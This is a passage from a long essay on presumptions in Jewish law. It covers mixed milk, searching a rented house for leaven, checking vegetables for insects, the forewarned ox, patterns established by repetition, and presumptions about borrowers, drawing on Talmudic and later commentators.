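Their main example is a dairy that combines the milk of a large herd in which 5 percent of cows have hidden defects that make their milk forbidden. A mixture is permitted only if it contains more than 60 times as much permitted milk as forbidden milk. Here about one part in 20 will be forbidden, which is far too much. With 100 cows giving equal amounts, the chance that the mixture meets the standard is under 4 percent. Yet most commentators permit the milk. Since most cows are healthy, each cow's milk has already been ruled permitted, and combining permitted milk does not make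 it forbidden.

The Rosh went further in a case about three identical pieces of meat, one of which is forbidden, though nobody knows which. The majority rule permits each piece. The Rosh allowed someone to eat all three together, or even to liquefy them and drink the mixture, although a third of it is certainly forbidden.

The Rosh's permission for all three pieces has no chance of being true, so it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a ruling must have some chance. If Heller's objection to dividing the animal rested on that idea, it would count against the Rosh as well. The worry about looking ridiculous might explain the objection better, but eating meat known to be one-third forbidden looks at least as odd as permitting half a cow.

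Both of these examples involve majorities, and the claim that rulings persist needs a limit before it can cover prior status. When a caretaker measures a bath and finds it short of water, food that people had treated as pure becomes impure retroactively, because the measurement is new evidence about what they had presumed. Mixing milk gives no new evidence about the cows' health, so the earlier ruling can stand.

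## When must one check before relying on it?

Jewish law usually lets people rely on a presumption without checking. The caretaker of a ritual bath could avoid false presumptions by measuring the water before every immersion, but then nobody would need the presumption. The exceptions to this rule mostly arise when checking would be easy, and the leading case concerns a rented house.

### The rented house

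Jews may not eat or keep leaven during Passover, so they search their homes for it on the evening when the 14th of Nisan begins, a day before the festival. In Hadran's *Pesachim 4*, someone asks the Babylonian rabbi Nachman bar Yitzchak whether a man who rents a house on the 14th may presume that the owner has already searched it.

The rabbis first objected that the answer would make no practical difference, since the tenant could ask the owner. They replied that the owner was away. The tenant therefore had to rely on the presumption or go to the trouble of searching the house himself.

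Rav Nachman looked for the answer in a baraita, which states that anyone who reports having removed the leaven is believed, even women, slaves and minors, whose testimony did not usually count. He inferred that the house must already count as searched, much as a scholar who dies leaving produce is presumed to have tithed it. The rabbis objected that the baraita would then have stated directly that the house counts as searched. They suggested that it concerns a house that the owner is known not to have searched, but that members of his household say they searched. Their word is enough because the search is only a rabbinic duty, and under Torah law renouncing the leaven is enough.

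Rav Nachman's proof therefore fails, but nothing in the passage refutes the presumption. Maimonides accepted it. According to OU Torah's *1,103. Searching a Rented House*, he ruled that a tenant who rents on the 14th need not search.

Ri, the Tosafist, thought that if the owner is in town, the tenant must still ask him. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Iyun in Pesachim* explains that Ri was trying to make sense of Rav Nachman's proof, since a child's report seems to add nothing if the house already counts as searched. Ri answered that the owner was in town and the child's report saved the tenant from having to ask him. His second answer does not depend on a duty to ask. The household may be admitting that the owner never searched, and people believe them because they could have got the same result by keeping quiet.

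Yakovson reports that most commentators agreed with Ri about asking, but the Bach (Joel Sirkis, an early seventeenth-century Polish authority) did not. He pointed out that the rabbis said "let him ask" before they knew that houses are presumed searched. Once they had concluded this, he saw no further need to ask.

The passage seems to favor Ri. The rabbis mentioned asking the owner to show that the presumption would make no practical difference. If the presumption freed the tenant from asking, it would make a difference even with the owner next door. The Bach could reply that this was only a first thought, but the rabbis never withdrew it. They only changed the case to one where the owner was away.

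Shneur Zalman of Liadi, the founder of the Chabad movement, explains in section 437 of the *Alter Rebbe's Shulchan Aruch* why the presumption is not enough by itself. The house certainly contained leaven during the year, and the tenant is using a presumption about conduct, that owners search when they should, to overturn that prior status. He therefore required the tenant to ask the owner, or the owner's wife or household, if any of them is in town. If none of them is, the tenant may rely on the presumption and need only renounce any leaven that remains.

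### Slaughterers and fringes

The Talmud, in the translation on Sefaria, permits a slaughtered chicken found in the marketplace, because most people who slaughter are experts. But if the owner of a lost chicken finds it slaughtered on a rubbish heap in the market, everyone agrees it is forbidden, since someone may have thrown it away because the slaughter was invalid.

This presumption depends on a majority. Taragin, in *Resolving a Safek that can be Further Clarified*, reports that the Rif (Isaac Alfasi, an eleventh-century codifier) required people to question the slaughterer if he was nearby, and allowed them to rely on the presumption only if they could not ask him. Ran agreed, and extended Ri's view of the rented house to slaughterers. The Ba'al HaMaor (Zerachiah HaLevi, a twelfth-century critic of the Rif) and Ritva, a later Spanish authority, did not require asking.

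The Talmud's search for the source of the majority rule gives the Rif some support. Hadran's *Chullin 11* explains that the rabbis considered ten biblical laws as possible sources and rejected them all, because each might show only that people follow a majority when they cannot find out the facts. However, failing to prove that one may skip an available check does not prove that one must make it.

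Karo's Shulchan Aruch sides with the Rif on slaughterers who are present. People must test whether such a man knows the rules but need not ask whether he felt faint during the cut. Rashba thought fainting too uncommon to worry about. Communities later required slaughterers to get a scholar's approval, and customers could then rely on them without further tests.

To explain why a tenant should ask about leaven when a customer need not ask about slaughter, Ritva said only that presumptions are not all alike. Yakovson suggests that the search for leaven is special because its whole purpose is to resolve a doubt. People recite a blessing over the search, and the blessing is valid even if they find nothing. They don't recite one over checking vegetables for insects. If the rabbis wanted people to search because there might be leaven, it would be odd to let them skip the search because there probably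 is none.

The dispute about the house concerns a presumption about conduct, and the one about the slaughterer concerns a majority. Neither settles whether one must check before relying on a prior status. Yakovson compares them with a dispute about the fringes (tzitzit) that Jewish men attach to four-cornered garments. The Shulchan Aruch tells a man to check his fringes before he recites the blessing over them. The Taz thought the check was only to avoid a wasted blessing, since fringes that were valid yesterday may be presumed valid today. On this view, a man who puts on two such garments need check only one. The Magen Avraham, a seventeenth-century commentary on the same code, requires him to check both.

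Yakovson explains the Taz's view by ranking prior status above presumptions about conduct, because the same fringes were valid the day before. The Magen Avraham ranks a majority above prior status. The Magen Avraham lets people eat meat without checking for most of the defects that make an animal a tereifa, since most animals have none of them, but does not let a man assume his fringes are still valid because they were valid the day before.

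The case of the leprous house supports the Taz, because the Torah does not require the priest to look at the mark again before imposing the quarantine, though he usually could. But the presumption there leads to a strict result, so by not looking he risks only a needless quarantine, whereas a man who doesn't check his fringes risks wearing an invalid garment. The rule that a slaughterer should check his knife before each animal counts against the Taz, although slaughtering an animal is much more likely to damage a knife than a night in a cupboard is to damage fringes.

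### Why require a check at all?

Taragin offers two explanations of the duty to ask. The law may demand more diligence when better information is available, because a majority can be wrong. Or a question that someone can answer may not count as a doubt, in which case the rules for doubt, including majority and presumption, would not apply.

He tests these explanations on four kinds of case, including that of a child who reports that the house was searched. A child's word is not normally evidence, so it should not help if the tenant needs a real answer, but it could if he only needs to make some effort. Ri's first answer therefore fits the demand for diligence, though Taragin cautions that it explains a stage of the argument that the Talmud may not have kept. The test is also weak because the rabbis accepted a child's word about this search in particular, so it might count as a real answer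 here.

The Tosafists allowed people to eat eggs without checking for blood, because most eggs have none. This seems to conflict with the view that the law demands diligence whenever a check is possible, since people would then have to look. On the second explanation, a question might remain a doubt unless somebody already knows the answer. The owner of the house knows whether he searched it, but nobody knows what is inside an unopened egg, so the doubt is real and people can rely on the majority to settle it. Taragin adds that the Tosafists may have disagreed with the Rif. Blood may also have been so rare that diligence did not require a check.

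Very strong presumptions are easier to reconcile with the demand for diligence. Buyers may eat produce from a scrupulous seller without asking whether he tithed it. The Tosafists explained that someone who sends food to be eaten will take care that it is permitted, whereas an owner who leaves a house unsearched is less likely to cause a serious sin. On this explanation, the seriousness of a possible mistake gives the buyer less reason to ask, because it makes the seller more careful.

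Nahmanides drew a similar line for slaughterers. He thought that most were experts but that the majority was not overwhelming, so people should ask when they can. Taragin infers that an overwhelming majority would have made asking unnecessary. This makes sense if the reason for asking is to avoid error, since error is less likely with a stronger majority. If the reason were instead that an answerable question does not count as a doubt, no majority would apply, however strong.

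The last test is a check that takes great effort. Maharam Chalava, a medieval Spanish authority, thought a tenant who cannot reach the owner should search the house himself. Others disagreed, presumably because searching is hard work. Taragin suggests that if the reason for checking is diligence, even laborious checks might be required. If the reason is that a question with an available answer is not a real doubt, the answer might have to be easy to get. However, people who demand diligence seldom demand unlimited effort, so an exemption for hard work fits the diligence explanation just as well. The Talmud's question is whether to trouble the tenant with a search, which suggests his effort mattered.

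Overall, the demand for diligence explains more. It explains why the strength of the presumption matters, and it can allow for how burdensome checking is. The case of eggs is the main difficulty for it, but only if blood in eggs was fairly common.

### The frequent minority

If a majority excuses people from checking only when it is strong enough, the rule needs a threshold. Stein Hain (2025), in *Does a Statistical Minority (Mi'ut) Matter?*, asks why people check vegetables for insects when most vegetables have none. The usual answer is that insects are a "frequent minority" (mi'ut hamatzui), an exception common enough that people should look for it.

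Permitted food usually cancels a small amount of forbidden food mixed into it, but Gissinger explains in *Guide to Bedikas Tola'im* that a whole insect is an exception. It stays forbidden even in a vegetable hundreds of times its size, and eating one can break as many as six prohibitions.

*Insect Infestation And Our Food, The Halakhot Of Bugs* (Plotkin, 2018) describes three levels of infestation. If at least half of a crop usually has insects, Torah law requires a check. If less than half does but insects still turn up consistently, the rabbis require one. If insects are rare, no check is required.

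Authorities disagree widely about where the middle level begins:

| Authority | What counts as a frequent minority |
|---|---|
| Rivash (fourteenth century) | Close to half |
| *Mishkenot Yaakov* (nineteenth century) | A tenth |
| Shlomo Zalman Auerbach | A tenth |
| Nissim Karelitz and Chaim Kanievsky | 5 percent |
| Joseph Shalom Elyashiv | 5 percent in one report, 4 percent in a later one |
| *Shevet HaLevi* (Samuel Wosner) | No fixed figure; possibly well below a tenth |

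Gissinger explains that the test in *Shevet HaLevi* is whether insects appear regularly, even if the percentage is low. According to OU Kosher's *Checking Fruits & Vegetables*, Chaim Yisroel Belsky treated a tenth only as a guide and asked whether people would be surprised to find an insect in that kind of food. This is closer to the older practice Rabbi Yitzchak Dvir (2022) describes, in which people judged a vegetable by how often the cook or the townspeople had found insects in it.

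A percentage also depends on what one counts. Plotkin quotes a summary by the Orthodox Union, a large American certifier of kosher food, according to which Auerbach and Elyashiv counted whole products, such as a head of lettuce or a container of blueberries. Rabbi Schachter, an authority for the same organization, counted servings, because he is concerned with how many diners will eat an insect.

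Suppose that 2 percent of lettuce leaves carry an insect, scattered at random. A serving of five leaves then has just under a 10 percent chance of containing an insect, while a head of 20 leaves has about a 33 percent chance. With a threshold of 10 percent, the lettuce needs checking if one counts heads but not if one counts servings. With a threshold of 5 percent, it needs checking either way. The Rivash might not require a check even for the head, since a third is not close to half. Insects often cluster on the same plant, which would lower the figure for heads, so the choice of unit can matter less in practice. The Orthodox Union says that most vegetables get the same result under all these methods.

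A caterer serving 50 such heads would almost certainly serve an insect. Belsky held that the unit, and therefore the threshold, is the same in a home, a restaurant or a factory. But Elyashiv thought a restaurant's large quantities should count as infested, because they were unlikely to be free of insects.

### Lungs and checks that are no longer possible

The rules for vegetables borrow from the older practice of inspecting lungs. Butchers must inspect an animal's lungs even though most animals are sound, a rule the medieval authorities attributed to the rabbis rather than the Torah. Klass (2026), in *Daf Yomi*, collects several reasons for it. Rashi thought a lung defect was a reasonable suspicion, which fits the idea of a frequent minority. Another explanation is that such defects are easy to see and would probably be noticed later, after customers had cooked the meat and might be tempted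 to eat it anyway.

Klass also cites the *Pri Megadim*, an eighteenth-century commentary, for the point that lungs are much easier to inspect than other organs. *חיוב עיון בבדיקת חרקים* (Dvir, 2024) quotes Rashba, who reported a similar reason from Rabbenu Yonah. An adhesion on the lung is visible as soon as the butcher opens the animal, so a butcher who does not look seems to be shutting his eyes to a prohibition. On this reasoning, people may have to look for even a less common defect if looking takes almost no effort.

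If someone loses an animal's lungs before inspecting them, the meat is permitted. Plotkin explains that Rashba applied this rule to vegetables that someone cooked without the required check. No one can inspect them now, so they are permitted because most such vegetables have no insects. Rashba added a double doubt: perhaps there was no insect, and if there was, perhaps it fell apart in the cooking and no longer counts as whole. He limited this to vegetables of which a frequent minority are infested. For vegetables that are usually infested, Shabbatai HaKohen forbade the cooked food, but the Taz permitted it if there was even a remote chance that no insect had been present.

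In 1986, someone asked Auerbach and Elyashiv about restaurants and caterers, whose staff might not properly inspect large quantities of lettuce. Auerbach did not require them to check, relying largely on Rashba. Elyashiv reached the same conclusion but rejected the double doubt, because he thought an insect was certainly present. He relied instead on the comparison with lost lungs, and only in pressing circumstances. That comparison is strained because a caterer can inspect lettuce with effort, whereas no one can inspect a lost lung. Lost lungs are also permitted on the basis of a majority, which Elyashiv could not rely on if an insect was certainly present.

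Another case shows how a check can make matters worse. A Jewish owner wanted an observant man to slaughter his animals but said he would eat the meat whatever the inspection found. Klass reports that Tzvi Pesach Frank told the slaughterer not to inspect the lungs. The owner would then break only the rabbinic rule against eating uninspected meat, whereas if the slaughterer found a defect, the owner would knowingly eat a tereifa. *Tzitz Eliezer*, a collection of modern rulings, rejects this advice because most animals are sound, so skipping the inspection would guarantee a minor sin to avoid a major one that would probably never happen.

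When people must check, the law limits how hard they have to look. OU Kosher says that people don't have to cut corn off the cob or use a magnifying glass, and that an insect no one could identify without magnification is permitted. Restaurants may check a sample of a large quantity. Plotkin, writing for the Conservative movement's law committee, asks consumers only to inspect fresh produce with the naked eye in sunlight or equivalent light. He notes that certifiers have moved from triple washing to special soaps, light boxes and fine mesh cloths because each previous method missed insects. A Caesar salad at one inspected Manhattan restaurant still contained eleven insects.

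## How many times must something happen before it is presumed to recur?

Few oxen attack other animals, so when an ox first gores, its owner pays only half the damage. After repeated goring, the ox is considered "forewarned" (mu'ad) and the owner pays in full. The rabbis had to decide how much repetition this required.

### The forewarned ox

Exodus 21 makes the owner pay in full if people knew that his ox had been goring "from yesterday and the day before yesterday" and he failed to secure it. Hadran's *Bava Kamma 23* reports that Abaye counted three days in this phrase, so the owner pays in full from the fourth goring. Rava counted two, and took the words about failing to secure the ox to mean the goring now before the court, which is the third. Another Talmudic passage, which Avraham quotes in *Two Comments on the Presumption of a Mu'ad Ox*, assumes that full payment begins with the fourth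 goring. It explains that the ox is already forewarned after three, but the owner owes nothing more until it gores again.

In the Mishnah, Rabbi Yehuda required gorings on three different days for an ox to be considered forewarned, while Rabbi Meir required only three gorings, even on one day. Rabbi Meir argued that if gorings spread over time make an ox forewarned, gorings close together should do so all the more.

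His colleagues replied with a case from the laws of impurity, given in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 24*. A woman who bleeds outside her period on three consecutive days becomes impure as a zava, but bleeding three times in one day does not make her one. Rabbi Meir answered that the rule in Leviticus depends on the number of days for women and the number of discharges for men. He thought this did not affect his argument about oxen because the rule comes from the wording of the verse.

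Taragin, in *Is the Mu'ad Process Purely Empirical?*, reports a better answer to Rabbi Meir from some medieval authorities. Three gorings in one day may only show that the ox was ill or having a bad day. Suppose, for illustration, that a calm ox is ill one day in a thousand and gores whatever comes near it while it is ill. One such day is enough to explain three gorings in an afternoon, but gorings on three given days would require the ox to be ill on all three. The chance of that is one in a billion if the illnesses are independent, which they would not be if a single illness lasted three days. Rabbi Meir's reasoning still applies over longer periods, since three gorings in ten years could easily be three accidents and three in a month probably are not. Gorings that are closer together are stronger evidence, until they are so close that one passing cause could explain them all.

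Taragin also considers another explanation of Rabbi Yehuda's view, that becoming forewarned is a formal change of legal status and so must follow the Torah's procedure exactly. This would explain why his side compared the ox with the zava, whose status is certainly formal. It would also explain why some rabbis derived the rule about three years' occupation of land from the ox, although occupying a field reveals no tendency in the field. But the Talmud eventually dropped that derivation, so it is only weak support for this explanation.

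The law follows Rabbi Yehuda. Maimonides writes that an ox that gores even a hundred times in one day is not forewarned.

### Is the testimony about the ox or for its owner?

The rabbis asked whether three days of testimony are needed to establish what the ox is like or to warn its owner. The answer matters if an ox gored on three separate days but all the witnesses come to court on the same day. If the testimony serves to establish what the ox is like, the ox is now forewarned. If it serves to warn the owner, he can object that he has only just heard about the gorings.

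The rabbis looked for the answer in an early teaching about false witnesses. Three pairs of witnesses each testify to a different goring, and all turn out to have conspired. They must share the extra half of the damage they tried to make the owner pay. This is fair only if the first pair knew about the others. If the law required warnings on separate days, the first pair could say they had no idea anyone else would testify later. The rabbis therefore inferred that the pairs came on one day and that their testimony was about the ox.

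Rav Kahana pointed out that the last pair could still say they had come only to make the owner pay half. The rabbis suggested that the witnesses had been seen signaling to each other, or had come in one after another. Ravina suggested that they recognized the owner but not the ox. Half damages come only from the value of the ox, so witnesses who cannot identify it must be seeking full damages. They would be telling the owner that one of his cattle gores and that he should guard the whole herd.

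The same teaching requires the witnesses to testify in front of the owner as well as the court. This makes more sense if warning the owner also matters, since he can hardly guard against a danger nobody has told him about, even though three separate warnings are unnecessary.

### How far the presumption extends

The new presumption can be narrow. According to the Mishnah in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 37*, an ox may be forewarned for other oxen but not for other species, for people but not for animals, or for small animals but not for large ones. When asked about an ox forewarned only for Sabbaths, Rabbi Yehuda ruled that its owner pays in full for what it gores on a Sabbath and half on a weekday.

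Two Babylonian rabbis disagreed about whether the presumption is this narrow by default. Rav Zevid thought the Mishnah meant an ox that had met other species and left them alone. Without such proof, he held, an ox that has gored three oxen is forewarned for every species. Rav Pappa thought it is forewarned only for oxen until someone shows otherwise. Even on Rav Pappa's view, an ox that gores an ox, a donkey and a camel becomes forewarned "for all". Maimonides took this to mean those three species, while his critic Abraham ben David (the Raavad) took it to mean all animals.

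The Talmud leaves some patterns unresolved. For example, if an ox gores three oxen and then a donkey and a camel, the third goring could complete a series of oxen or begin a series of mixed species.

In *Doubt and Probability*, Avraham uses a case from Maimonides to show why the problem is hard. On six successive days an ox gores an ox, ignores a donkey, gores a horse, ignores a camel, gores a mule and ignores a wild donkey. The ox may dislike the three species it gored, or it may gore on alternate days. Maimonides ruled that it is forewarned only for those three species and only on alternate days. *Kehillot Yaakov*, a twentieth-century work, objects that either explanation makes the other unnecessary. If the ox dislikes horses, there is no reason to think it will spare them tomorrow.

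Avraham answers that the court cannot tell which explanation is right and may not take money when in doubt, so it charges full damages only where both explanations predict a goring. This defends the ruling without assuming that the ox has such an odd temperament.

### How the ox loses the status

Rabbi Yehuda thought an ox becomes harmless again after three days without goring. Rabbi Meir thought it does so when children can pet it without being gored. The law follows Rabbi Meir on this point, but it follows Rabbi Yehuda on how the ox becomes forewarned. Rav Nachman defended this combination by saying that Rabbi Yose had held both views and that his reasoning was sound.

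The children make this a demanding test. One rabbi compared their petting to inciting a dog, so an ox that tolerates it has shown more restraint than one that was merely quiet for three days.

The status can also end in part. An ox forewarned for Sabbaths loses that status after three Sabbaths without goring. On Rav Zevid's reading, an ox that is dangerous to both people and animals stops being forewarned for animals once it has stood near them three times and left them alone. Sumakhos, an early rabbi, disagreed, arguing that an ox still dangerous to people must be dangerous to animals too.

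### The sons who died after circumcision

The Talmud's main discussion of repetition, in tractate Yevamot (translated on Sefaria), concerns a woman whose first two sons died after circumcision. Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi, who compiled the Mishnah, said she should not circumcise the third. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel said she should circumcise the third, but not the fourth if the third also dies.

Another early source reverses who held which opinion, so the rabbis looked for an actual case. Three sisters in Sepphoris had each lost a son after circumcision, and when the fourth sister came to Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel, he told her not to circumcise her son. This does not prove that he required three deaths, since he might have told the third sister the same. The rabbis suggested that the story might instead show that the deaths of different sisters' sons count together. Rava concluded that a man should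 not marry into a family with three cases of epilepsy or leprosy.

The Talmud explains that some families have thin blood that does not clot well. This fits hemophilia, which sons inherit through their mothers, and helps explain why sisters are counted together. Sefaria's *Kessef Mishneh on Mishneh Torah, Circumcision 1:18*, Joseph Karo's commentary on Maimonides, adds that the warning still applies if the woman has her next son with a different husband.

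Rav Yitzchak bar Yosef then reported that Yochanan had told a third sister to go ahead after two deaths. Abaye warned Rav Yitzchak that he was permitting something forbidden and dangerous. Yet Abaye relied on the report when he married Huma, whose first two husbands had died, and he died too. Rava was astonished that Abaye had taken the risk, because Abaye himself had called Rav Yitzchak unreliable.

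### Does danger explain the difference between two and three?

Rav Yosef, a Babylonian rabbi, was asked whether the law follows Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi and said yes. Asked whether it follows Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel, he said yes again, and the questioner wondered whether he was being mocked. Rava explained that each rabbi prevails on different subjects:

| Subject | Occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| A woman whose husbands die | Two |
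| An offender flogged for the same sin | Two |
| A set pattern of menstrual bleeding | Three |
| A forewarned ox | Three |

Rava's answer does not mention circumcision. Karo quotes the Rif, who placed it with marriage because a life may be in danger. Danger is a good reason for a lower number in these two subjects, since it protects the next child or husband, but it does not explain why the rabbis waited for a second death, when caution alone would be a reason to stop after the first.

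The rule for flogging is harder to explain by danger to life. When an offender who has been flogged twice repeats the sin, the court locks him in a narrow cell and feeds him barley until his stomach bursts. The lower number leads to his death, so concern for life would favor a higher one.

In *Learning from Experience*, Avraham reports that Nahmanides, Rashba and others used the rules of doubt to explain the division. They thought the Talmud had never decided between the two rabbis. A court may not take money when the law is in doubt, so the owner of an ox gets the benefit of the doubt until the third goring. *Keren Orah*, a later commentary, asked why an ox should then need three peaceful encounters to become harmless again. Two should be enough, because the law is then in doubt again and the owner should keep his money.

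Avraham replies that overturning a settled status takes strong evidence in either direction, and the law sets the threshold at three. But a woman also loses a settled status when the law bars her from remarrying after two husbands have died, so his principle needs an exception for danger. Rabbi Meir's test with the children, which became the law, gives no number.

Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi may have agreed that an ox becomes forewarned only after three gorings. Taragin notes that the Mishnah requires three and records no dissent. Nahmanides thought Rabbi Yehuda would have required only two, consistent with his view elsewhere. But if becoming forewarned is a formal procedure laid down in the Torah, he could have accepted three for the ox and still used two in other cases.

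### When repetition is only coincidence

The rabbis did not treat every repetition as a pattern. Thin blood could explain the deaths of the sons, but the deaths of a woman's husbands needed a different explanation. One was that sexual relations with her were dangerous. Rav Ashi instead blamed her constellation, meaning the influence of the stars. On his view, even a fiancé who died before the wedding or a husband who fell out of a palm tree would count toward the pattern.

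In *Scientific Generalization and the Problem of Induction in Halakha and Beyond*, Avraham cites the commentary *Mekor Chaim* for the principle that three events create no presumption unless they have a plausible common cause. The commentary's example is three split grains of wheat found in Passover dough. Rav Ashi's appeal to the stars seems to undermine this principle, since the stars could be blamed for anything. Avraham replies that astrology was the science of the time and had its own limits. Without such limits, fatal accidents on three third Sundays would require people to close main roads every third Sunday. He would not forbid a widow to remarry today based on a theory he considers false.

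Chaim of Brisk, a leading Talmudist who died in 1918, explained why three events can be enough when there is a plausible cause. Rav Huna declared a man insane only if he went out alone at night, slept in a cemetery and tore his clothes. Each act could have its own explanation; he might have torn his clothes while lost in thought. When he does all three, insanity is a simpler explanation than three unrelated ones. This is also true of two acts, though less clearly, so the required number remains a choice.

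### Does repetition reveal a nature or create a habit?

In Chaim's explanation, the events are evidence of a tendency that already existed. Repetition could also cause the tendency, if an ox that gores three times gets used to goring. The deaths after circumcision can only be evidence, because each child dies once and cannot pass a habit on to his brother.

The next page of Tractate Yevamot, in Sefaria's translation, has a case that points the other way. A woman has had three childless marriages, so the law presumes she cannot have children. Her first two husbands want back the money they paid her on divorce, arguing that she must have been infertile all along. The rabbis let her answer that she has only now become weak.

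*Yevamos Daf 65*, a short survey of the question, reports that Elchonon Wasserman found this puzzling because he thought the third occurrence shows what was true from the beginning. *Kehillot Yaakov* answers that every woman's fertility declines with age, so this case is unlike the others. It also cites the Tosafists' view that her claim lets her keep the earlier payments but cannot make the third husband pay. Her claim may therefore depend more on who holds the money than on how repetition establishes a presumption.

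A medieval dispute about prayer illustrates the difference between evidence and habit. Each autumn, Jews begin adding to their daily prayers a phrase praising God for making the wind blow and the rain fall. For the first thirty days, a man who cannot remember whether he said it must repeat the prayer, because he probably used the old wording out of habit. After that, he may assume that he said it.

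Maharam of Rothenburg, a thirteenth-century German authority, did not want to wait thirty days. Three prayers a day for thirty days comes to ninety repetitions, so on the first day he recited the beginning of the blessing, up to the new phrase, ninety times. He relied on Rabbi Meir's argument about the ox, reasoning that if ninety repetitions spread over a month are enough, ninety in one day should be more than enough.

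Maharam's younger contemporary Rabbenu Peretz objected to comparing the prayer to a goring ox. He argued that gorings close together establish that an ox is a gorer, but the prayer depends on training the tongue. Shimon Shkop and others concluded that Rabbenu Peretz saw the gorings as evidence and that Maharam thought they created a habit.

Avraham argues that this is backward. The law follows Rabbi Yehuda, yet Rabbenu Peretz never objected that Maharam was relying on a rejected opinion. Avraham infers that Maharam and Rabbenu Peretz each thought Rabbi Meir and Rabbi Yehuda agreed about habits. If both Rabbi Meir and Rabbi Yehuda believed that close repetition is a good way to form a habit, as Maharam needed, then Rabbi Yehuda must have required three days because he saw gorings as evidence. If both believed that it is a poor way to form one, as Rabbenu Peretz held, then Rabbi Yehuda's requirement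 of three days makes sense if gorings create a habit.

This is ingenious, but it assumes that the two early rabbis disagreed about only one thing. It also fits badly with Rabbenu Peretz's words, which contrast the ox with a habit. A reader of Avraham's column added that the Talmud connects Rabbi Meir's view with a fast declared after three people died of plague in one day. Those deaths were evidence of an epidemic and could not have been a habit. If Rabbi Meir's argument was about evidence, Rabbenu Peretz was right that it does not show how to form a habit of speech.

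David Abudarham, a fourteenth-century Spanish writer on prayer, gave a more practical reason for the objection. Maharam left out the preceding blessing, and practicing a phrase by itself may not help a man who reaches it in the middle of the full prayer. The Rosh nevertheless leaned toward Maharam. Avraham suggests as a reason that a man's attention will wander during ninety repetitions, and if he still makes no mistake, this shows that he picks up new wording quickly. The Shulchan Arukh accepts Maharam's method.

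The Chazon Ish, a leading twentieth-century authority, said that some presumptions by repetition rest on evidence and others on habit. It would be surprising if both needed the same number of events. Avraham thinks the number was never a measurement, and compares it to a university degree that takes three years in every subject, although some subjects take longer to learn.

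## What may be presumed about how people behave?

A court treats an ox as dangerous only after several gorings, but it will presume some things about people without knowing anything about their past. The leading example concerns a borrower who says he repaid a loan before it was due.

### The borrower who says he paid early

Suppose a lender and a borrower agree on a date for repayment, and the borrower later says he paid before it. Resh Lakish ruled that the court should not believe him. In Hadran's *Bava Batra 5*, he adds that a lender would be glad just to be repaid on time. Abaye and Rava disagreed because a man sometimes happens to have money and pays at once so that the lender will not pester him later.

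The rabbis looked for evidence in a Mishnah about neighbors whose shared courtyard wall has collapsed. Either neighbor can make the other help rebuild it to a height of four cubits, about two meters. If the builder later says that his neighbor never paid his half, the court presumes that he did. The rabbis thought this ruling would be too obvious to state if the neighbor claimed to have paid when the wall was finished, so he must be claiming to have paid during the work, which suggests that people do pay early. But a share of the cost may fall due as each row is built, in which case he paid on time.

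A neighbor owes nothing for the part of a wall above four cubits unless he uses the extra height, for instance by building a second wall alongside to support a roof. The court then presumes that he has not paid, which seems to favor Resh Lakish. But he had an unusual reason to wait, since he may have doubted that a court would make him pay.

With no proof either way, some judges followed Resh Lakish and others followed Abaye and Rava. The Talmud's final ruling follows Resh Lakish, though it gives no reason to think he was right about borrowers. His presumption even lets a lender collect from a dead borrower's orphans without swearing that the father never paid, an oath creditors must usually take before collecting from orphans.

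In later law, the presumption that borrowers do not repay early applies only if the parties set a due date, because the borrower presumably told the lender that he needed that long to find the money, according to a column in the Jewish Press (2018). The borrower's heirs can rebut the presumption with witnesses or a signed receipt, according to another Jewish Press column (2018). Claiming that the lender forgave the debt is unlikely to help them, because Moses Isserles, in a gloss on the Shulchan Arukh that appears in the Jewish Press (2017), held that lenders are also presumed not to forgive loans before the due date.

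The kind of loan may matter too. Jewish law forbids interest between Jews, so Resh Lakish's borrower saved nothing by paying early. Many bank loans today cost less if they are repaid early, so Resh Lakish's claim that people don't pay before the due date is much less plausible for those loans.

### Why would he lie?

If the lender sues only after the due date, a borrower who claims he paid early has an extra argument. The court would have believed him if he had said he paid on the due date, so a liar would hardly have chosen the weaker story. The rabbis asked whether this argument, known as "Why would I lie?", prevails over the presumption that borrowers do not pay early.

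The argument assumes that the borrower knows which stories courts accept. If he has never heard of Resh Lakish's rule, "I paid early" will seem to him as good as any other lie, so his choosing it is little evidence that he is telling the truth.

Sefaria's *Bava Batra 6a* includes one attempt to settle whether the presumption that people don't repay loans early outweighs the argument that a debtor could have told a better lie. In another Mishnah, a debtor who says "I already gave it to you" owes nothing, while one who says "nothing of yours is in my possession" must pay. The second man may mean that he paid early. If so, he loses even though he had a better lie available, so the presumption is stronger. The rabbis replied that he may mean there never was a loan. A man who says he never borrowed is admitting that he never repaid, so if there was a loan, he must pay it.

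Aspaqlaria concludes from a different case that the argument "Why would I lie?" outweighs a prior status. If the presumption about early payment could withstand that argument, it would be stronger than a prior status in this respect. Yet Heller ranked prior status higher when two pairs of witnesses contradict each other. The two kinds of presumption are therefore hard to rank in a single order of strength.

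### The borrower who admits half

*Bava Metzia 3a-b* (Steinsaltz Center, 2016) points out that another presumption about debtors helps to explain a rule that seems backward. Suppose a lender claims 100 dinars. Under Torah law, a borrower who denies the whole debt pays nothing and need not swear. A borrower who admits to owing 50 must pay the 50 and swear that he does not owe the rest, although he seems the more honest of the two.

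The Babylonian rabbi Rabbah explained the oath by the presumption that nobody is brazen enough to deny a debt to his creditor's face. Hadran's *Bava Metzia 3* gives his reasoning. The borrower may owe all 100. He would like to deny the whole debt but is ashamed to, and he would like to admit it all but does not have the money yet, so he admits half and tells himself that he will pay the rest later. Because he is delaying payment and does not mean to steal, he will probably balk at a false oath, so the Torah makes him swear to get him to admit the full debt.

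Sefaria's *Bava Kamma 107a* connects the borrower's shame with gratitude for the lender's favor. The rabbis there therefore apply the rule to loans but not to deposits, where the person holding the money is the one doing the favor.

Rabbah's explanation does not cover everyone who has to swear. Rabbi Chiya described a borrower who denies owing any of the 100 dinars claimed, after which witnesses prove that he owes 50. Rabbi Chiya made him swear, even though his brazen denial might make his oath seem worthless. He argued that witnesses should count for at least as much as a man's own admission. The Tosafists and Nahmanides explained even the ordinary oath without the presumption. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion, they thought that a partial admission lends weight to the rest of the lender's claim.

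Rashi used the presumption to explain the other half of the rule, that a man who denies the whole debt needs no oath. He thought a man who does this to his creditor's face must be telling the truth. Ohr Somayach's *Bava Kama 107-113* reports that the Tosafists rejected this explanation too. It adds that later generations were less upright than the people who stood at Sinai, so the rabbis eventually required an oath from those who deny everything. Hadran's *Shevuot 41* credits this oath to the Babylonian rabbi Nachman.

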